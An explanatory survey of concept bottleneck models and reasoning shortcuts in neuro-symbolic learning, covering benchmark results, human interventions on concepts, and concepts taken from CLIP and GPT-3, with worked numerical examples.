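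In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that replaces true and false with degrees of truth. They scored the predicted answers and concepts by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls as missed cases or false alarms increase.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts |
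|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Patterns of colored shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 |

In the first task, DeepProbLog got the sum right and the digits wrong nearly every time. The researchers chose tasks they knew had shortcuts, so the results show how severe the problem can be but not how often it occurs. Marconato and colleagues cite many other published cases but consider its frequency in real applications hard to estimate.

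Bortolotti and colleagues also wrote a program that counts the assignments consistent with a task before anyone trains a model. For three yes-or-no concepts joined by "and", it found 6, one for each ordering of the concepts, including the correct one. For an exclusive-or of three concepts, it found 24, because each ordering works as is or with any two concepts flipped. With only one training example instead of all eight, the exclusive-or had 192.

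DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the simulated driving task switched to the ambulance's rules. The score of a classifier built on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, fell less, from 0.90 to 0.81, even though its estimated concept score was only 0.43. Poor concepts can cause failures under new rules, but these scores don't predict how large the failures will be.

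### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Far fewer labels can be enough when the concepts look distinct. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares each new image with labelled examples. With one labelled example per concept, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on the even and odd digits and from 25% to 94% on the colored shapes. The method assumes that the network's representations of each concept form a separate cluster. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither this method nor ordinary concept labels eliminated shortcuts on real driving photographs.

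Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. In the example with 4 and 5 and with 3 and 2, the number of consistent readings depends on the labels for each pair:

| Labels for each pair | Consistent readings |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product, so three wrong readings remain, although Marconato and colleagues write that the two tasks together leave only the correct one. An extra task helps only if it rules out wrong readings that the other tasks allow, and somebody has to find such a task and label its answers.

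Renaming a network's concepts after training works if the network has only swapped their names, but it can't separate concepts that the network has merged. On the even and odd digits, DeepProbLog used only about half of the available digits, so renaming could not have fixed its concepts.

Where shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. A method called *bears* trains several networks to give the right answers using concepts that differ as much as possible between networks, then averages their predictions. If half of the networks classify a pedestrian as a red light, the average is uncertain about both concepts, while all the networks agree on green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes more computation than training one.

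A single network usually can't represent this uncertainty because it treats the concepts as independent. In the exclusive-or task, an image of 1 and 0 could equally well mean (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network that gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1 gives (1, 1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although that pair would produce the wrong label. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one model and matches or improves on *bears* in tests of how well its confidence reflects its accuracy.

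Reporting uncertainty can reduce the number of concept labels needed, although it doesn't correct any concepts itself. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the concepts on which *bears* is least certain reduces shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by DeepProbLog's own confidence, which is often high even when its concepts are wrong.

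## Training networks on human-labelled concepts, 2020 to 2026

Labelling some concepts helps prevent reasoning shortcuts. Researchers who built the first concept bottleneck models went further and labelled every concept in every training example. Training penalizes the network both when it names the wrong species and when its value for a concept such as "red wings" differs from the label.

### Visual attributes

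The idea is older than AlexNet. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) used named properties to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Kumar and colleagues trained 65 classifiers, each for one visual attribute such as "mustache" or "round face", and a final classifier compared the scores for the two photographs. The system classified 83.6% of the pairs in a standard test correctly, with 24% fewer errors than the best previous method. The researchers expected some cues to be hard to put into words, so they also trained classifiers for resemblance to parts of particular people's faces. Combining both kinds raised accuracy to 85.3%, compared with 99.2% for people.

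Named attributes also make it possible to recognize something from a description alone, as with the zebra in Harnad's example. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) tried this in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, using photographs of 50 kinds of animals. The web page for the data, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 photographs and a table of 85 attribute values for each animal. The table came from earlier psychological research.

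The program learned to detect the attributes from photographs of 40 of the animals. It then used the table to identify the other ten animals in photographs it had never seen. Suppose the program assigns a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "striped" and 0.1 for "lives in water". A striped land animal then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a plain sea animal scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The actual method also adjusts for how common each attribute is.

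Gao (2016) reports the results in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. The program identified 40.5% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A variant that first compared each photograph with the 40 familiar animals, then inferred the attributes from those animals, got 27.8% right. An ordinary classifier reached 65.9%, but it needed labelled photographs of the animals it had to recognize.

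Better image features helped less than they first seemed to. ISTA later listed a score of 57.1% for the same method with features from a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet includes some of the supposedly unseen animals. With test animals that are not in ImageNet, the score was 44.1%.

### The concept bottleneck

Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than these attribute-based programs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept, and trained those units to match human labels. The network up to this layer is a function *g* that turns an input *x* into concept values, and the rest is a function *f* that turns those values into an answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

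They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, *f* learns from the human concept labels and *g* learns separately to predict those labels. The two parts only come together afterwards.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions. It can therefore learn to give less weight to concepts that *g* predicts badly.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, so errors in the answer can also change the concept values.

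Joint training minimizes

*L*(answer) + *λ* × [*L*(concept 1) + *L*(concept 2) + …],

where each *L* is a loss and *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. If *λ* is close to zero, this is almost the same as training an ordinary network, and the units in the bottleneck can represent anything.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The X-ray figures in the table are root mean square errors, in grades.

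| Model | X-ray error | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out afterwards) |
| Species and concepts predicted side by side | 0.425 | 16.2% | not given |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but this was a favorable case because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, even the joint model made somewhat more errors than the ordinary network. The most accurate bird model learned from the concept labels but did not have to base its answer on them, so correcting one of its concepts would not change its answer.

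For the ordinary network, Koh and colleagues looked for a concept direction for each label after training, much as TCAV does. This gave an error rate of 9.3%, only slightly better than always answering "no", because only about one bird label in ten is a "yes". The F1 scores, which cannot be inflated by always answering "no", were 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the bottleneck. Training on named concepts evidently made them much easier to read from the network. It did not settle whether the units represented the concepts they were named after, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) soon disputed that they did.

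The bird labels also ignored variation within a species. Each original label came from one online worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed about distinctions such as red and reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. If most of the photographed cardinals were male, the brownish females would also be labelled as having red wings.

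### Fewer X-rays and new backgrounds

A sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays was about as accurate as an ordinary network trained on all of them. This is useful when patients are hard to find, but it takes 2.75 times as many labels (0.25 × 11), because each X-ray needs ten concept labels as well as a grade.

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simplified case in which everything is linear. Let *d* be the number of inputs, *k* the number of concepts, and *σ*²_Y and *σ*²_C the amounts of random noise in the answer and the concepts. With plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

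[(*k*/*d*)*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C] / [*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C].

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and noise of 1 in the answer and 0.1 in the concepts, this limit is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. A few carefully labelled concepts therefore help most when the final answer is hard to judge consistently.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and placed each species on its own kind of background, such as a forest path, for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share a concept such as "black wings", so the bottleneck models had learned it against several backgrounds. They would lose that advantage in the garden where every red-winged bird sits at a red feeder, because there the background matches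 the concept itself.

### Correcting a concept

The bottleneck also lets people correct a model while using it. In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the right one, and the model recalculates its answer.

Suppose a model has three concepts and computes each species' score as a weighted sum of their values. For a photograph of a male cardinal, it predicts 0.9 for red wings, 0.8 for a conical beak and 0.1 for a crest, because a leaf hides part of the head. A birdwatcher can see the crest and changes 0.1 to 1:

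| Species | Weights for wings, beak, crest | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2, 1, 3 | 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.9 | 34% | 1.8 + 0.8 + 3 = 5.6 | 98% |
| Summer tanager | 5, −1, −2 | 4.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.5 | 63% | 4.5 − 0.8 − 2 = 1.7 | 2% |
| Song sparrow | −2, 3, −1 | −1.8 + 2.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 3% | −1.8 + 2.4 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.2% |

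The model calculates the probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. One correction changes the answer from tanager to cardinal. But if the birdwatcher had instead changed red wings from 0.9 to 1, the tanager's probability would have risen from 63% to 70%. That correction is also accurate but makes the answer worse, so it matters which concept a person checks first.

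On the X-rays, replacing the model's predictions for two concepts with the radiologists' labels reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues had ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on separate data. The independent model did best when they corrected all ten concepts, because its second part had learned from true labels. It did slightly worse than the others when they corrected none.

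Interventions can also fail. When Koh and colleagues set *λ* to only 0.01 on the X-rays, the joint model's concepts matched the labels less well, and replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error.

Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after several corrections. Each correction covered a group of related concepts, such as all the wing colors, and Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random. In some of the bird models, the second part received raw scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious value to enter for "yes", and the researchers used a score higher than 95% of those in training. A joint model that passed on probabilities improved more with corrections, but its error rate without them was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

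In these tests, a program looked up the stored labels instead of asking a birdwatcher or radiologist. For birds, these were the majority labels for the species. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species can differ.

### Missing concepts

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, nothing else in the input helps predict the answer. In probability notation, this is *p*(*y*|*x*, *c*) = *p*(*y*|*c*). Knab and colleagues explain that when this assumption is false, a model may lose accuracy, or the missing information may leak through the concept values.

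Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example from a collection of clothing pictures in which the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three kinds are equally common, a model that knows only that a garment is a top can correctly identify which kind it is only a third of the time.

A test with photographs of celebrities in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) had an even larger gap, with 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a model that used only their true values could name at most 64 of the classes. If the classes were equally common, its accuracy could not exceed 25%.

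One fix is to add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that can carry information the concepts leave out. This can restore accuracy but weaken interventions. Suppose one of these units in the cardinal example has learned to recognize tanagers and adds 5 to the tanager's score. After the birdwatcher corrects the crest, the tanager still scores higher, 6.7 to 5.6. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that unlabelled units made interventions significantly less effective.

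Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the side channel but trained their model to favor the concepts over it. They also measured how much the model's answers depended on the side channel. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network even when concepts were missing, and it still responded to corrections. But users still have no explanation in words for the part of an answer that comes from the side channel.

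### Concepts as vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead gave each concept more room. Their model computes two lists of numbers for every concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept's probability *p*:

concept vector = *p* × (present vector) + (1 − *p*) × (absent vector).

Suppose the probability of a crest is 0.1, the "present" vector is (2, 1) and the "absent" vector is (0, 3). The mixture is (0.2, 2.8). If a birdwatcher says there is a crest, the model uses (2, 1) instead. During training, the program randomly makes some of these corrections itself, so that the final layer learns to use them.

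The model computes both vectors from the photograph, so the "present" vector for another crested bird might be (2.5, 0.5). The difference could hold useful information that the yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the shape of the crest. In tests on three artificial datasets and on photographs of birds and celebrities, these models were at least about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they improved more from interventions than standard bottleneck models.

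The extra room makes the model harder to interpret. The explanation still shows "crest: 0.9", but the answer depends on the whole vector, which may contain information unrelated to crests. Kalampalikis and colleagues mention work suggesting that such leakage is inherent in these models.

### When one correction changes other concepts

In the original design, correcting one concept leaves the predictions for the others unchanged. If a user tells the model that a bird's body is mostly yellow, the model's estimated probability of a yellow crown doesn't rise, even though a yellow crown is now more likely. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by predicting how concepts vary together as well as how likely each one is.

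Their model gives each concept a score *s*, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), and treats the scores as draws from a joint bell curve. If a user's correction moves the first score from *s*₁ to *s*₁′, the expected value of the second becomes

*s*₂ + (covariance / variance of the first score) × (*s*₁′ − *s*₁).

Suppose the scores are −1 for a yellow body and −0.4 for a yellow crown, the variance is 4 and the covariance is 3. If a correction raises the body score to 2, the crown score becomes −0.4 + 0.75 × 3 = 1.85, where 0.75 is the covariance divided by the variance. The probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.40 to 0.86 without anyone correcting it directly.

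A very large correction would overwhelm the evidence in the photograph about the crown, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit the correction to values that are plausible under the model. They found that corrections improved accuracy significantly more with their method than with earlier ones, on artificial data and two sets of photographs, one of them the bird collection. The bird labels probably make this easier than it would be in practice, because all birds of a species have identical labels, so a correction to one concept is also strong evidence about the others.

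Other researchers have modelled these dependencies differently. In 2022 Marton Havasi and colleagues had a model predict the concepts one after another, each based on the ones before it. However, users correct concepts in any order, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that such a model can then only approximate how a correction affects the other concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a 2024 approach in which a separate network learns to update all the concepts after a correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues let people specify the links between concepts, so that correcting "clothes" can also change "tops".

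*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, assumes that each bird belongs to one of several hidden groups and that concepts are independent within a group. Suppose two groups are equally likely, and the probabilities of a black crown and a black throat are both 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. If a user confirms a black crown, the probability that the bird belongs to the first group rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With enough groups, this method can represent any pattern of dependence between yes-or-no concepts, whereas the bell curve allows only linear relationships between the scores.

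All these methods use a user's time more efficiently when the new case resembles the training data. For an unusual bird with a yellow body and a black crown, however, their updates could make a correct prediction wrong.

### Splitting broad concepts into narrower ones

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tried to get detailed concepts from broad labels. They noticed that if a model represents "contains vegetables" as a vector, the vector may already differ between dishes with onions and dishes with carrots.

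Their method collects the vectors for all training images in which the model detects vegetables. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Each item becomes a possible sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its positive examples. The method repeats this for images without vegetables. People can then name each sub-concept by looking at its strongest examples.

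A new model trains on these automatic labels together with the original ones. It estimates the probability of the broad concept in two ways and averages them:

*p* = ½(*p*₊ + 1 − *p*₋).

Here *p*₊ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that require vegetables, and *p*₋ is the highest among those that require their absence. If *p*₊ is 0.8, for "onions", and *p*₋ is 0.3, the probability of vegetables is ½(0.8 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.75. This assumes that the list of sub-concepts is complete. A dish whose only vegetable is leek could get a low *p*₊ if no sub-concept covers leeks.

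Hill and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including artificial pictures of kitchens whose exact contents they knew, and in a study with users. The method found understandable sub-concepts that had no labels in the original training data. The new models were competitive with other methods in accuracy, and users could improve an answer by correcting a broad or narrow concept. The method reduces labelling, but somebody still has to label the broad concepts and recognize the narrow ones.

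### The cost of labels

Kumar and colleagues paid online workers less than $5,000 for more than 125,000 face labels, which took a month to collect. They kept a label only if three workers agreed on it. The price was at most about four cents per label. The bird collection originally had 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels, which would cost almost $150,000 at four cents each.

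Labelling whole categories takes much less work. Lampert and colleagues' table needed 50 × 85 = 4,250 entries, compared with about 2.6 million for labelling every photograph separately. But such a table gives male and female cardinals the same wing labels, and it would be useless for X-rays, where patients with the same grade can have different symptoms.

Medical labels also require experts. In the X-ray data, radiologists had assessed most concepts only in patients who showed clear arthritis at some point, and the researchers assumed that everyone else had none of the signs. This made the two lowest of the original five grades almost impossible to tell apart, so Koh and colleagues merged them. They also dropped eight of the 18 concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays, which left too few examples to learn from. A rare sign can matter a great deal to a patient, but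 only a very large collection contains enough labelled cases of it.

Knab and colleagues write that fully labelled datasets are rarely available. Their survey includes two papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They attribute part of this growth to language models and models trained on captioned images, which can suggest concepts and detect them without anyone labelling each picture.

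## Taking concepts from language and vision models, 2022 to 2026

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 can write the concept vocabulary. To detect the concepts in pictures, most researchers have used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021.

### Images and text in one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers (vectors) of the same length. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains the training objective. A batch of 100 images and their texts allows 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairings, of which 100 are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the other 9,900, so the vectors for a photograph and a phrase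 that describes it end up pointing in similar directions.

If the squares of the entries in each list sum to 1, the cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose CLIP represents a photograph as (0.6, 0.8), "red wings" as (0.8, 0.6) and "long beak" as (0.6, −0.8). The photograph scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for red wings and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 for a long beak. A program can use these scores as concept values. Nobody has to label any photographs, because the phrase supplies the concept direction.

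Real lists have hundreds of scores, and a small change in one can change the answer. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) corrected some wrong answers by changing a single score by 0.03.

### Post-hoc bottlenecks

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted existing networks into bottleneck models without retraining them:

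1. They collect a direction for each concept. A linear classifier can find it from about 50 images with the concept and 50 without, as in TCAV. If the network is CLIP's image network, the direction can come from the concept's name instead.
2. They calculate each photograph's score along every direction.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict the answer from these scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
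4. If the concepts leave out too much, they train another classifier on the full representation and add its output.

The example images can come from a different collection than the training data. For skin tumors, the researchers took eight concepts from another dataset. The bottleneck ranked a malignant tumor above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network.

Eight concepts were nearly enough there, but 170 were too few for a set of 100 everyday categories, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Using 527 concepts from ConceptNet (a database of everyday facts), with directions from CLIP's text network, raised accuracy to 60.0%. Adding the optional fourth step, a side channel, raised it to 69.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP recognizes common concepts such as "thorns" more reliably than specialist ones such as the "blue-whitish veil" of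 some melanomas.

### Asking a language model for concepts

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the most important features of each category, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Their program then deleted long phrases, near-copies of a category's name or of another concept, and concepts that CLIP barely detected in the training images. This left 211 concepts for 200 bird species and 4,505 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

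The program next adds a layer to an ordinary image network, with one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match CLIP's scores for that concept. It rescales both sets of values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes them and maximizes their cosine similarity. Cubing turns a value of 2 into 8 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the clearest examples matter most. The program drops any unit that still matches CLIP's scores poorly. A final linear layer predicts the category, using 25 to 35 concepts per category.

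Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used many more concepts. For their method, LaBo, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each category, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. The program removes category names and phrases that give them away, such as "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake. It then chooses 50 phrases per category by adding two scores:

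- Discriminability is higher for phrases that fit few categories. The program converts a phrase's average CLIP score for each category into a share *p* and calculates Σ *p* ln *p*. With two categories, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal shares give −0.69.
- Coverage is higher when every candidate phrase resembles at least one of the chosen ones. This discourages the program from choosing 50 versions of "red wings".

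This gives 10,000 concepts for 200 bird species. CLIP scores each photograph for every concept, and a linear classifier predicts the category from those scores. The classifier starts with a higher weight between each phrase and the category GPT-3 wrote it for, which helps when examples are scarce. With one labelled image per category, LaBo averaged 63.4% on 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's representation directly. With all the training data, LaBo scored slightly lower than that classifier, 85.7% compared with 87.4%.

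The phrases often described the images poorly. One of the most important concepts for the Arctic tern was a list of the places where it breeds, which a photograph can't show. Yang and colleagues asked online workers which of ten images from a category fit one of its important phrases, and on average the workers chose 24% of them. When the ten images were the ones CLIP scored highest for a phrase, they chose only 14%. The blurry images in two of the datasets account for part of this. But choosing phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates raised the 14% to 22.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection method favors specific phrases that CLIP matches poorly to images.

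### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A vocabulary written in advance can include concepts that CLIP does not detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for concepts CLIP already represented, by training a sparse autoencoder on its image representations. Each item in the autoencoder's dictionary is a direction in the space that images and text share, so they named it after the closest of 20,000 common English words. A linear classifier then predicts an image's category from how strongly each item is present. The same dictionary worked for four classification tasks.

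The names depend heavily on the word list. The program named two items "bridge", but it distinguished them once the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with bridges of those kinds. In a user study, items far from any word in the list often had no consistent theme, and some consistent items had the wrong name. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) replaces the word list with a multimodal language model, which summarizes the images with the highest scores for an item.

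The concept names were good enough to help correct a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water. Removing every concept that did not describe a bird raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 57.5% to 71.3%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. The same correction could help the classifier that learned to detect the red feeder, if one of its concepts were named "feeder".

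### Accuracy compared with unrestricted networks

For LaBo and discover-then-name, the unrestricted model in the table is a linear classifier on CLIP's full representation.

| Method | Task | Bottleneck | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Birds | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Label-free | Birds | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| | ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| LaBo | Birds | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| | ImageNet | 84.0% | 83.9% |
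| Discover-then-name, smaller CLIP | ImageNet | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| Discover-then-name, larger CLIP | ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |

Only comparisons within a row are informative, because the methods start from different networks. Even the post-hoc and label-free papers describe using the same bird network but report different accuracies for it, 61.2% and 76.7% respectively.

The accuracy gaps are small, and using concepts doesn't account for all of them. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave the ordinary ImageNet network an equally sparse final layer, its accuracy fell to 74.4%, so sparsity explains almost half of the label-free model's loss. LaBo's tiny lead on ImageNet is not meaningful, especially since the researchers measured it on the same images they used to choose settings.

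### Random words

When LaBo was trained on all the ImageNet training data, the source of its concepts made almost no difference to its accuracy. Phrases from the largest and smallest versions of GPT-3 both gave 84.0%, and phrases from Wikipedia gave 84.1%.

Yan and colleagues went further and made each concept from one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, bird identification was as accurate with the random words as with GPT-3's descriptions. With 256, it was still nearly as accurate, but with 64, the random words' accuracy dropped sharply. At 64, phrases that combined random colors with the word "wings" did better than the random words, presumably because they were related to birds.

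The number 512 matters because that is how many numbers were in CLIP's representation. In the example with two numbers, the photograph's scores were 0.96 and −0.28. A linear classifier can recover the original representation from them:

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × (−0.28) = 0.8.

The directions for "accordion" and "Tuesday" would work just as well. Any two directions are enough to recover two numbers, and 512 are enough for 512, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their directions in CLIP are nearly at right angles, so each repeats little of the others' information.

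Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for random directions. Suppose a linear classifier with weights *w* uses a representation of *d* numbers. If another classifier can use only the scores along *k* random directions, the average squared error of its best imitation is at most

*λ*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² when *k* is less than *d*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *λ* is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With *d* = 512, using 256 directions halves the limit, while using five lowers it by only 1%. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore not evidence that any of them matches its name.

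Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, found a similar effect without training a classifier. CLIP can identify an image by comparing it with each category's name, and adding a description to the name, such as "which has a round shape" after "waffle", had improved its accuracy. On eight datasets, GPT-3's descriptions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 58.56%, but random words and characters raised it to 58.57%. The dimension argument doesn't apply here, because the category's name stays in the text and no classifier learns to recombine the scores. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of the text.

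Because of their result, Yan and colleagues looked for a small vocabulary. Their method learns a few directions that separate the categories well, then replaces each with the closest phrase from GPT-3. With 32 phrases, it identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that used human labels for 312 attributes. However, phrases that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet categories did equally well, at 60.4%. This suggests that the accuracy did not depend on precise descriptions of these species, although ImageNet does include many birds.

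### Visual grounding and a limit on concepts

Srivastava and colleagues tried to fix both the detection of concepts and the way researchers measure success. Their model, VLG-CBM, also gets its candidate concepts from a language model. An object detector that accepts written descriptions then looks for each concept in the training images and draws a box around it. The program ignores low-confidence boxes and deletes concepts the detector never finds, including many that aren't visible, such as "loud music". The remaining boxes provide yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer. The model also trains on crops of single boxes, so that it learns to link a concept to the right part of the picture.

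A weakness of these labels is that the detector checks each photograph only for the concepts listed for its category. If "red wings" were on the cardinal's list but not the summer tanager's, a tanager with clearly red wings would get the label "no". The labels can therefore contain information about the species that is not part of the concept's meaning.

Srivastava and colleagues limit what random concepts can achieve by comparing models that use the same average number of concepts per category, counted as nonzero weights in the final layer. With an average of five, a person can check every concept behind an answer. The first two columns below use CLIP's image network, and the last uses a network already trained to identify the birds.

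| Concepts | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | Birds, bird network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 42.0% | not applicable |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

Limiting the number of concepts separates meaningful concepts from random ones with CLIP, but with the bird network, random directions beat the label-free model and came within seven percentage points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the bird network's representations are already sorted by species, so even a few random scores carry a lot of information about the answer. The limit is therefore a weaker safeguard when the underlying network has trained on the same task.

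An explanation that shows users only a model's five most important concepts can leave out much of what determined its answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species, the label-free model changed its answer for 49% of the birds and LaBo for 81%.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the final layer's learned weights with concept values computed from a text about each category. The model compares these values with those of a photograph, so a user can add a category by describing it, much as Lampert and colleagues did with their table of animal attributes.

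### Adding a few human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combined CLIP with human labels for just 340 images. They argue that CLIP's answers about particular concepts are unreliable, but that it usually places similar images close together. Their method therefore uses a Gaussian process to predict a concept's value in a new image, mainly from the labelled images that CLIP places nearby. The similarity between two images at distance *r* is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2*ρ*²), where the method learns *ρ* from the data. Similarity falls to 61% of its maximum at distance *ρ* and to about 1% at 3*ρ*.

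The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which is high for images far from any labelled example. Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, asking for labels on the concepts the model was least certain about.

The table shows how well each model detected the concepts themselves. Each score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". A model that always answered "no" for a concept present in a fifth of the images would score 0.44.

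| Model | Images with human labels | Artificial shapes | Celebrities | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | none | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| LaBo | none | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 340 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process with CLIP | 340 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | all | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

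Without human labels, most concept scores are close to what a model could get by ignoring the image. On the celebrity photographs, all three models without human labels still had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on the final task, predicting gender.

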